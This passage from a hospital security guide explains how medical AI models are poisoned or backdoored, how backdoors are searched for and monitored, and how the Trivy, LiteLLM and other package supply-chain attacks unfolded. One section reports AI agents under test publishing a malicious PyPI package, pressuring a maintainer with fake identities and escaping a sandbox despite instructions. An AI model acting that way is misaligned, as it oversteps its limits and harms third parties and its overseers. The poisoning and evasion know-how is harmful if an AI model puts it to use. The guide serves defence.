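If the lab in case B confirms that the engineer's checkpoint is its own file, AppSec knows who made the model and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it learned something harmful in training. To check for that, staff have to run the model on test cases, examine its weights or watch it in use. Each method works only under certain conditions, and a well-hidden backdoor can go undetected by all three.

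### How harmful behaviour enters a model

During training, a program repeatedly gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the intended one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It adjusts them the same way for true and false examples, so anyone who can add or relabel examples can influence the model without access to its code.

| Route | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
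|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The large general collection a model first learns from, often text from the public web | A way to publish or edit pages that the collection will include |
| Fine-tuning data | The smaller set of examples for a particular task | Access to the records or labels, for example through a job at a hospital or labelling contractor |
| Direct edit | Selected weights in a finished model | A copy of the file and a way to distribute the altered version |

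A poisoned or altered model file has the same format and size as a sound one, with the same tensors in the same shapes. Only the values differ, and those change with every training run. The harmful behaviour is usually spread over many weights that the model also uses for its normal tasks, so a reviewer has no separate piece to find.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested developers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.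 The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The team measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise above 50 meant the writing had noticeably broken down. Poisoning with 100 documents failed, but 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text.

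One likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so they don't contradict what the poisoned documents teach. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

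The behaviours were simple, and the largest model was small by current commercial standards. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal or repeated the experiment on larger models, so the result is a good reason not to rely on clean data to dilute poisoned documents, but it does not prove that 250 documents would compromise a commercial product.

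### Experiments on medical language models

In the best-known medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2025, Alber and colleagues added false medical information to The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models, and examined the models trained on it. Even a small amount of misinformation could produce a harmful model, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. NYU Langone, the health system where the lead researcher works, puts the amount at as little as 0.001% of the training data. For a collection of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

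Existing benchmarks did not detect the poisoning, according to *Data Poisoning*, an account of the study by the market-intelligence company AMPLYFI. This attack didn't need a trigger, so an ordinary question on the right subject could have exposed it. It may also be easier to dilute than a backdoor, because accurate text on the same subject contradicts the false claims. Souly and colleagues tested only attacks with triggers, so their fixed number of poisoned documents may not apply here.

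Editing weights directly can be more precise. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* described inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts and found that the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. A real attacker might change a single fact, such as the maximum dose of one drug. Most exams would not test that fact, and one wrong answer on a 1,000-question exam would lower the model's score by 0.1 percentage points.

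Two later studies extended this work to clinical and fine-tuned models. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 case study on breast cancer, found that poisoned and edited clinical models were hard to tell from a clean one on standard measures. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* in October 2025, also found that fine-tuning on poisoned data caused little change in performance on medical benchmarks. The weights shifted noticeably, however, which might offer a way to detect the attack. Fine-tuning on clean data also shifts weights, so a hospital would need a clean model with similar fine-tuning for comparison.

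Human review can also miss harmful outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, an earlier version of the *Nature Communications* paper, gives examples of harmful advice with a plausible justification. A busy clinician may accept such advice.

### Medical imaging, and estimates for healthcare

There is less evidence on medical images. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed security research on healthcare AI and found it very uneven across clinical settings and types of attacker. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025. The table gives the ranges it reports from laboratory experiments. Success means how often the model misbehaved on inputs containing the trigger.

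| Type of model | Poisoned samples | Success | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, the usual type for medical images | 100–500 | 70–95% | Mostly collections of everyday images, with some medical ones |
| Vision transformer, a newer type of image model | 200–400 | 65–85% | General image benchmarks |
| Language model | 250–500 | 60–80% | Fine-tuning on standard text datasets |
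| Language model trained on human ratings of its answers | 100–250 | 60–75% | Artificial ratings |
| Language model that several institutions fine-tune without pooling their data | 250 | At least 60% | Simulation with one malicious participant |

These figures show that the attacks work in a laboratory, but they do not give a reliable success rate for hospital X-rays or CT scans, because each range combines different triggers, tasks and datasets, and the imaging figures come mostly from non-medical images.

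Abtahi and colleagues then used this evidence to construct eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare AI. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered X-rays to a million-image collection, and a pneumonia model starts to miss cases in particular groups of patients. They estimate that a hospital would take six to 12 months to notice this attack, and that a poisoned organ-allocation system would go unnoticed for three to five years. In a third scenario, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms so that AI note-taking tools feed false histories into future training data. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this attack would cost US$20,000 to US$200,000, but they have low confidence in the scenario.

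All these delays and costs are expert estimates. The paper's summary mentions the six-to-12-month delay in the same sentence as the laboratory findings, so a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement. A security team can use the scenarios to decide what to protect, but presenting the numbers to a hospital board as observed rates would be misleading.

No public report seems to confirm that anyone has deliberately poisoned a model in clinical use. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because the accuracy checks most hospitals run would not detect a backdoor, and staff would probably attribute a subtle failure to ordinary bias or a change in patients.

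### How many test cases a hospital needs

If an error affects a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen test cases include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an error occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, p is 0.001. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the number of test cases needed is n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), or about 2,995. This is approximately 3 ÷ p.

| Error affects | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including one |
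|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If a model makes no errors of a certain kind in 3,000 test cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate of that error is below 1 in 1,000 for patients like those in the test.

Reviewers also have to recognise the error. If they spot only 80% of the errors they see, the number of cases needed for a 1-in-1,000 error rises to about 3,744. Far more cases are needed when the harmful errors look like ordinary ones. If a model is normally wrong in 5% of cases and poisoning raises this to 5.1%, detecting the rise with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, would take about 296,000 cases. The figure of 3,000 therefore applies to a distinctive failure, such as a triage model that gives a large, obvious collapsed lung the lowest priority.

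The chance of finding a backdoor through testing depends on how often its trigger appears in the test cases. If the trigger never appears, the tests can't reveal the backdoor, whether the hospital runs 3,000 cases or 3 million. If the trigger appears by chance in 1 of 50,000 X-rays and works 70% of the time, the hospital needs about 214,000 X-rays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Staff would probably dismiss a single failure as an ordinary mistake.

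Models are still worth testing on local cases, because a trigger might occur naturally at some hospitals, such as the label a particular brand of scanner prints in the corner of an image. A publisher whose test images came from other scanners would never encounter a trigger that appears every day at a hospital using that brand. Local testing also finds many failures unrelated to attacks.

### Comparing patient groups and model versions

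A good average can hide a failure that affects only one group of patients. Suppose the triage model in case A detects 90% of collapsed lungs overall but only 75% in women over 70. If the hospital treats the 90% as known, it needs about 33 women over 70 with collapsed lungs to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If women over 70 account for 10% of the X-rays, and 1% of those show a collapsed lung, collecting 33 cases would take about 33,000 consecutive X-rays. The hospital can find them much faster by searching its archive for X-rays on which radiologists have already reported a collapsed lung.

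If a hospital tests 20 patient groups with a 5% false-alarm risk for each, on average one will look worse by chance. The hospital should choose the groups before it sees the results and collect new cases for any group that fails. Abtahi and colleagues warn that staff may overlook a targeted attack because it resembles a known health disparity. A confirmed gap is unsafe for those patients whatever caused it, so the hospital can restrict the model's use without first proving sabotage.

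The hospital can also compare a model with its earlier versions. It keeps a fixed set of cases, runs them through each update and has a clinician review every case where the result changed. Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader scheme called MEDLEY, which runs several different models and looks for groups of patients on whom they disagree more than usual. They say they have not validated the scheme or assessed its cost.

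Comparing versions of a model cannot reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. Comparing products can also miss a backdoor if they share a base model. The discharge-summary tool and the visit-note tool in the earlier inventory both run on version 2 of model M, so a backdoor in M could make both give the same wrong answer.

### Searching for a trigger in an image model

Testers can search for a trigger using a technique called trigger inversion, which requires access to the model's weights. For a model that sorts images into categories, a program looks for a small change that would move many different images into the same category, and repeats the search for each category. If one category takes an unusually small change, that change may be the trigger or something close to it.

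The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started work in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. It was more powerful than analysing the weights directly but needed much more computation.

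Some models contain natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. A chest X-ray model could similarly learn that images from portable machines come from sicker patients. A search for triggers can find such a shortcut but does not reveal whether somebody planted it. Either way, the hospital learns that a feature with no medical meaning can change the result.

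A detection method that works on one kind of AI often fails on another. TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain, so a tool for testing photograph classifiers would not be ready to test the model that produces the three-dimensional CT outlines in case B. The search also assumes that the trigger covers only a small part of the image, so a slight alteration to the whole image would be harder to find.

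The hospital can do a simpler test without the weights. It copies a set of X-rays, masks the margins, printed labels and side markers on the copies, and runs the model on both sets. If results change for more than a few images, the model is using something outside the patient's anatomy. The test can find a trigger only if the images contain one. But if the model works just as well on masked images, the hospital can ask the vendor to mask every image before analysis, which would block any trigger placed in those areas.

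### Scanning open-weight language models

Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, but the number of possible backdoor triggers in text is enormous, and a trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that language models had made the traditional detection methods obsolete and that detection was still unsolved.

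In February, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without searching every possible phrase. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner uses formatting markers from the model's chat template to make it repeat fragments of its training data, then picks out suspicious phrases. It tests each phrase for three signs: the model's attention to the phrase is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, its output becomes much less varied, and incomplete versions of the phrase also activate the backdoor.

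*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In a harder test, with backdoors that made the model write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

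The approach depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples, which it may not do when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional series. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner, not the whole tool, but Microsoft also says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed responses. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images as well as text.

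Other scanners read the weights without running the model. In TrojAI, weight analysis was quick and worked best on small models when the tester had reference models for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference models. It ranks every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible trigger, and it ranked part of the true trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The tests used two small language models, one of them GPT-2-medium, from 2019.

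Khilar also tested eight models trained to evade the method. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model's weights, but other tokens outranked it in the combined ranking. Khilar identifies the cause but does not fix it. A hospital would also need a rule for deciding when the top token is suspicious, because some token ranks first even in a clean model.

Scanning many models for altered weights raises the same problem of false alerts as file scanning. *TokenScanner (2026)*, which checks add-ons for image generators rather than clinical tools, caught 96.6% of backdoored add-ons but also flagged 11.0% of clean ones. If 1 add-on in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 1 alert in 115 would be real. Weight scanners are therefore more useful on the few models that a hospital is about to put into clinical use than on everything its staff download.

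When a scanner flags a possible trigger, staff can confirm it by running the same inputs with and without the phrase. If the model's behaviour changes, the hospital should replace the model rather than try to repair it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because testers cannot be certain that nothing remains. Further fine-tuning on the hospital's own data may weaken a backdoor, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, but the hospital cannot assume it is gone.

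### Watching the model while it runs

Tests before release cannot find a trigger that nobody thinks to try, but a monitor can examine every real input, including the first one that contains the trigger. Some monitors check activations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates while it processes an input, because a triggered input may produce a distinctive pattern in them.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations into features, which they used to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, they already knew the triggers, and a hospital testing a model would not.

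A similar analysis in TrojAI was inconclusive. Reese and colleagues compared the features of a clean question-answering model with those of a poisoned one whose trigger was the word "playfully". The features differed on text containing the trigger, but by a similar amount on harmless text. The researchers looked only at neutral words such as years and city names, which may have hidden the effect.

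Simpler detectors may need less prior knowledge. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors that recognised when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. They had a greater than 99% chance of ranking a random bad case above a random normal one. Some learned from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the backdoor's trigger. The researchers built the backdoors themselves, so it is unclear how well the detectors would work on a backdoor planted by someone trying to evade them.

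A hospital cannot read the activations of a hosted service, so it can monitor only the outputs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a system that checks whether the meaning of a model's answers has drifted from a baseline. Its accuracy was 92.5% with no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoor responses. The researchers tested one backdoored model and call for trials on more models and more than 1,000 responses.

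### Checking answers against medical knowledge

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a language model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A program extracts the medical claims from an answer, looks for each one in the graph and flags any it cannot find. AMPLYFI reports that this caught more than 90% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Those figures imply that about 80% of the flags were correct. The proportion would be lower in a hospital if harmful claims were rarer there than in the test.

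This check doesn't need a trigger or the model's weights, so a hospital can use it on a hosted service. It also catches ordinary mistakes. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 paper on clinical oversight, recommends it together with tests for deliberate misinformation, because benchmark scores alone cannot show that a model is safe.

Checking a model's output against a knowledge graph tests it only against general facts. The graph lists metformin as a treatment for type 2 diabetes, but that does not make it right for a patient with severe kidney failure. The check also misses an allergy left out of a discharge summary, because there is no false claim to find. It may flag a new drug until somebody updates the graph. An imaging model's output may contain no claim to look up.

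*How to make Medical AI Systems safer* (2025) warns that attackers can also put false content into the document collections that medical systems retrieve from before answering. If the checking program uses the same collection as the model, one false document can cause the model to give a wrong answer and the checking program to accept it. The hospital should therefore keep the checking database separate, restrict who can edit it and record where each entry came from.

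For systems that retrieve documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes instructions hidden in a retrieved web page or clinical note as often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. A hospital can test for this weakness by adding harmless instructions to sample documents and checking that the system ignores them.

### A test plan by clinical risk

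The plan below uses the risk ratings from the hospital's inventory. The case numbers come from the arithmetic above, not from a published standard, so the hospital can change them if it chooses a different error rate.

| Risk | Example | Tests before use | Checks during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Staffing prediction | 300 past cases, enough to find a distinctive error in 1 of 100 | Compare predictions with what happened each month |
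| High | Chest X-ray triage, sepsis prediction | 3,000 past cases; about 33 known positive cases for each main patient group; masked images for imaging models; a trigger scan where a suitable tool and the weights are available | Rerun the fixed test set after each update; clinicians report cases that the model missed |
| Critical | A system that changes treatment before a clinician sees the result | All the High tests, then a trial in which the system runs without affecting care | Limits outside the model, such as a maximum dose that it cannot override |

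A limit enforced outside the model is the only item in the table that still works when every test has missed a backdoor. A triggered model could recommend ten times the correct dose, but separate software would block it. The limit doesn't prevent harm from a wrong dose within the permitted range, so the hospital needs the other checks too.

The way the hospital runs the tests also affects what they can find:

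1. Set the pass marks before running the model. Otherwise, staff may find reasons to accept a poor result.
2. Use cases that the developer could not have trained on, such as the hospital's most recent ones.
3. Have clinicians decide the correct answers without seeing the model's output.
4. Keep the cases private. If a vendor has them, it can tune the model to pass.
5. Save each output with the model's hash or, for a hosted service, its version and the date. The hospital will need these records if it later has to review past patients.
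6. Send unexplained failures to AppSec as well as to the clinical team, since a pattern that looks like a medical problem may have a security cause.

In case A, the hospital can run 3,000 recent X-rays through the triage product, along with archived X-rays of known collapsed lungs. It can also compare the product's results on masked and unmasked copies. It probably can't examine the weights, so it should ask what tests the vendor ran for hidden behaviour in the downloaded checkpoint. Accuracy figures alone would not answer that question.

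In case B, the hospital has the weights, but the language-model scanners do not apply to a CT model. The imaging group can instead fine-tune a second model from the lab's signed release on the same scans, run both models on 300 new scans and ask a radiologist to inspect the outlines wherever the organ volumes differ substantially. This comparison could reveal a change that affects only the engineer's copy, if the change shows up on ordinary scans. If the lab's own training data was poisoned, both models could be affected and the comparison might show no difference.

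## Securing the packages, containers and build tools around a model

If the hospital in case B fine-tunes its CT model again from the lab's signed release, the engineer will still run it with software that other people wrote. A malicious package on the workstation can copy passwords and patient scans even if the weights are sound.

### Direct and indirect dependencies

A dependency is a package that a program needs to run. The engineer's CT project names only a few direct dependencies, such as MONAI, PyTorch and nibabel. Each needs further packages, which have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches them all. The engineer may never have heard of these indirect dependencies.

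Machine-learning projects tend to depend on many packages, because one project may have to read specialised file formats, do arithmetic on GPUs, track experiments and deliver results, and separate open-source teams write the libraries for each job. Even small tools need many. When the software developer Simon Willison had Python's package installer, pip, record everything that two command-line tools required, the file ran to 519 lines.

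Packages often accept a range of versions for each dependency, such as "1.80 or later", and the installer normally picks the newest one that fits. A malicious release can therefore reach a project within minutes, without anyone on the project asking for an update.

### How attackers get a release published

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name close to that of a popular one, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Someone who mistypes the popular name installs the malicious package instead. Attackers can also register names that AI coding assistants have made up.

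A malicious version of a package that people already use spreads much faster, but the attacker first needs a way to publish it. Willison summarises Filippo Valsorda's survey of 18 such compromises in 2024 and 2025. Five began with phishing and about five with the theft of a long-lived credential. In three, a maintainer had handed the project to someone untrustworthy, and in one an attacker re-registered an expired domain.

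The other four began in the build workflow, a script that a service such as GitHub Actions runs automatically to test, package and publish code. The workflow often holds the credentials for publishing. Some workflows insert text from outsiders, such as the title of a proposed change, into a command. An attacker can then put their own command in the title, and the workflow will run it.

### PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

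PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package named `torchtriton` that the PyTorch team kept on its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so in December 2022 an attacker was able to upload a different package under it without stealing anything. Pip then installed the PyPI copy instead of PyTorch's. Anyone who used pip to install the Linux nightly build between December 25 and 30 could have received code that collected files such as SSH keys, which let a user log in to other computers. The PyTorch team renamed the dependency and reserved the new name.

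Ultralytics publishes a popular library for YOLO object-detection models. In December 2024 an attacker used script injection in GitHub Actions to get into its build process, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, and the resulting releases installed a cryptocurrency miner. The project's real workflow built the first malicious releases, so a record of their origin would have looked normal. A few days later the attacker published more malicious releases with an old token that the project had not revoked.

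### Trivy and LiteLLM in 2026

Trivy is a free scanner from the company Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in software and containers. Many teams run it in their build workflows, often through a GitHub Action, which is a ready-made workflow step. On March 19, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the scanner and changed two of its Actions to steal credentials. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, gives these exposure times:

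| Component | Time exposed |
|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours |
| `setup-trivy` Action | About 4 hours |
| `trivy-action` Action | About 12 hours |
| Docker Hub images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, from March 22 | About 10 hours |

Aqua Security (2026) puts containment at about 20:38 UTC on March 19, but the advisory's window for `trivy-action` ends nine hours later. A team checking its build logs should use the longer window.

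The attacker had broken in once before, in late February. The maintainers replaced their credentials afterwards but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time, so the attacker may have used one that still worked to read the new ones. In March the attacker changed 76 of the 77 version tags (labels such as "0.34.0") of `trivy-action` to point to malicious code. Any workflow that requested one of these versions then received the attacker's code, which searched the build machine for credentials before letting the normal scan run.

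LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use many language-model services through one interface, ran Trivy in its build workflow. PyPI attributes the attack on LiteLLM to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. On March 24 the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Both versions stole cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys. According to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack, version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran every time Python started, so installing it put a computer at risk even if no program there used LiteLLM.

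Accounts differ on how long the releases were live and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were live for about 40 minutes, and one analyst counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. Integrity360 (2026), a security company, dates the quarantine to 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload, which fits PyPI's account better. LiteLLM advises users to check for anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC.

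LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installations a week. PyPI compared this with the 119,000 malicious downloads and estimated that 40–50% of installations were taking whatever version was newest. The estimate assumes that the day was typical. Many downloads come from automated systems, so the download count is not a count of victims.

The attack might have lasted longer if the malware had worked properly. Integrity360 reports that a mistake made it launch copies of itself until FutureSearch's system crashed, which led the company to find it. Days later the same campaign compromised the Python library of Telnyx, a communications company. The malicious releases were available for 3 hours 42 minutes, until reports from trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine.

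### Whether the attacks reached healthcare

It is unclear whether the March attacks harmed any healthcare organisation. The maintainers' notices do not name the organisations that installed the malicious releases, so they do not show whether any were hospitals. As a precaution, *Aqua Security Trivy Supply Chain attack* (2026), a notice on the code-hosting site of the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, asked developers to check which versions of Trivy their projects used. The notice is not evidence of a breach.

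A supplier could have lost credentials that protect hospital data even if the product it shipped was clean. In the hospital's inventory, the four tools based on model M are the most likely to use LiteLLM. The hospital can ask the suppliers of those tools whether any of their computers installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, and whether they ran an affected Trivy component between March 19 and March 23.

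### Attacks by AI agents under test

AI agents have also attacked package ecosystems while researchers were testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that published a malicious package on PyPI during an exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in later simulated tests by AISI, GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in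 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. These rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and the models may have noticed that the environment was simulated.

### Controlling what the hospital installs

A lock file lists every package a project uses, including the indirect ones, with its exact version and hash. An entry might look like this, with a shortened hash:

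```
nibabel==5.3.2 \
    --hash=sha256:3c7a...e19b
```

The installer refuses any file whose hash doesn't match the recorded one. The common command `pip freeze` gives weaker protection because it records versions without hashes. Until PyPI changed its rules in 2026, an attacker with publishing rights could have added a new file to an old release, and a project that fixed only the version number might have installed it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old and knows of no case in which anyone exploited the gap. A lock file protects a project only between updates. If the engineer had refreshed it during the LiteLLM attack, it could have recorded the malicious version's hash as the correct one.

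An internal mirror is a server that holds the hospital's own copies of packages, so that staff do not install directly from the internet. AppSec should set clinical and research computers to use only the mirror, because an installer that can also reach PyPI may install the public copy, as happened with `torchtriton`. Mirrors that automatically fetch whatever staff request will pass on malware. They may also keep a malicious file after the public site has removed it, as Trivy's maintainers warn.

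The mirror itself needs prompt updates. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's package server, according to Fortune (2026). The notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight related vulnerabilities (linked in Willison, 2026), so a hospital that uses Artifactory should run at least that version.

A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, stops the installer from using very new releases. Since version 26.1, pip has supported a setting like this one, where `P3D` means three days:

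```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

The malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases were all quarantined within four hours, so this setting would have blocked them. It would have been less effective against the 2022 attack on PyTorch, because the malicious package was available for about five days and anyone who installed it after the third day would still have received it.

Waiting doesn't protect a workflow that requests a GitHub Action by tag, because an attacker can move an old tag to malicious code. The workflow should request the Action by its full commit identifier, just as the hospital pins a model. In the Trivy attack, even this wasn't always enough. Versions of `trivy-action` from before April 9, 2025 fetched `setup-trivy` by tag, so a team that had pinned `trivy-action` to an old commit could still have run malicious code from `setup-trivy`.

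### Controlling how software is built and published

A traditional PyPI token works until someone revokes it, so a thief can use it months later. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system instead gives an approved build workflow a token that soon expires. LiteLLM's maintainers have since adopted it, and so have Telnyx's, according to Akamai (2026). An attacker who controls the approved workflow can still publish, as happened at Ultralytics, so maintainers should also require a person to approve each release. Hospitals seldom publish packages, but they can ask whether their vendors use both measures.

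A tag on a container image can move in the same way as a tag on an Action, so the hospital should request images by digest, which is the image's hash. Trivy's maintainers report that users who did this were unaffected. Checking the publisher's signature would probably have helped less, because the advisory's list of malicious files includes a signature for the 0.69.4 image. The attacker seems to have triggered the normal release process, which signed the result. A signature added by the hospital's own AppSec team after its checks would have been more useful here.

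Security scanners need the strictest limits, because teams tend to trust them and run them next to valuable credentials. The malicious Trivy Action could read secrets from the memory of the process that ran the GitHub workflow. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* warns that some common setups also let the scanner's container control the whole machine through a connection called the Docker socket.

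It is safer to run the scanner in a separate job with a read-only copy of the files. The job should have no publishing token, cloud password or patient data, and should have network access only to what the scanner needs, such as its vulnerability database. Tools that install packages to examine them should run under the same restrictions. One of the 15 systems in Anthropic's incident was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

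The table shows which controls would have mattered in each case. Users are the people who installed the software, and publishers are the people who released it.

| Incident | Route in | What would have protected users | What would have protected the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Same name on the public index | Hashes; a mirror limited to approved packages | Registering the name on PyPI first |
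| Ultralytics, 2024 | Commands injected into the build workflow | Hashes; waiting period | A workflow that never runs text from outsiders; revoking old tokens |
| Trivy, 2026 | Credentials that survived an earlier breach | Actions fixed to safe commits; images requested by digest | Revoking every credential at once |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | Hashes; waiting period | A scanner without secrets; short-lived credentials |

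LiteLLM's official container image is an example of user-side controls working. It pinned its dependencies to specific versions, and LiteLLM reports that customers who used it were not affected.

### Waiting periods and urgent patches

The risk of installing a malicious release depends on how often a project takes new versions. If a vendor's build installs the newest version of every dependency once a day, at a random time, the chance that it runs during a given attack is the length of the attack divided by 24 hours. The second row assumes the vendor uses a lock file and refreshes it once a week.

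| | LiteLLM (2 h 32 min) | A 12-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| Newest versions every day | 11% | 50% |
| Lock file refreshed weekly | 1.5% | 7% |
| Either, with a three-day wait | 0% | 0% |

The wait also delays fixes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026). A strict three-day wait would go against that advice for any flaw whose fix came out the same day.

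The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the wait starts when a version is released, not when the warning is published. PyTorch 2.6 had been available for about three months when the flaw it fixed in weights-only loading became public in April 2025, so a hospital with a three-day wait could have installed the fix immediately. The wait delays patching only when developers publish a fix and the warning about it within the same few days.

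The hospital needs a quick exception for those cases. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. AppSec can do the same by hand for one package at one exact version and leave the wait in place for the rest. If an attacker on the network could use the flaw against a clinical system, installing the fix that day is usually the better choice, but the fix can wait three days if the flaw is in a feature the hospital has turned off.

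An attacker could disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix, so AppSec should confirm that an independent vulnerability database names that version as the fixed one. It should also look for a matching release in the project's source repository. Willison points out that the malicious LiteLLM releases had no match there, and neither did those of Axios, a JavaScript package that attackers compromised a week later. Looking for a match takes a few minutes and would have exposed both attacks, though not the first malicious Ultralytics releases, which came from the project's own workflow.

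### Matching an SBOM to known vulnerabilities

An SBOM lets a hospital find affected software without searching every computer. A matching tool looks up each package address in the SBOM, such as `pkg:pypi/nibabel@5.3.2`, in a vulnerability database and checks whether that version is listed as affected. OSV (2026) lists versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM (`pkg:pypi/litellm`) as affected, so an SBOM containing either would produce a match.

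Matching works less well against malicious releases than against ordinary flaws, partly because the record may come too late. OSV's record of the Trivy attack is dated March 23, four days after the first malicious release, which had already been removed. A match by then identifies computers to investigate but can't prevent the theft. The hospital should keep the SBOM for each past version of a product, since the current one may no longer list the malicious release after an update.

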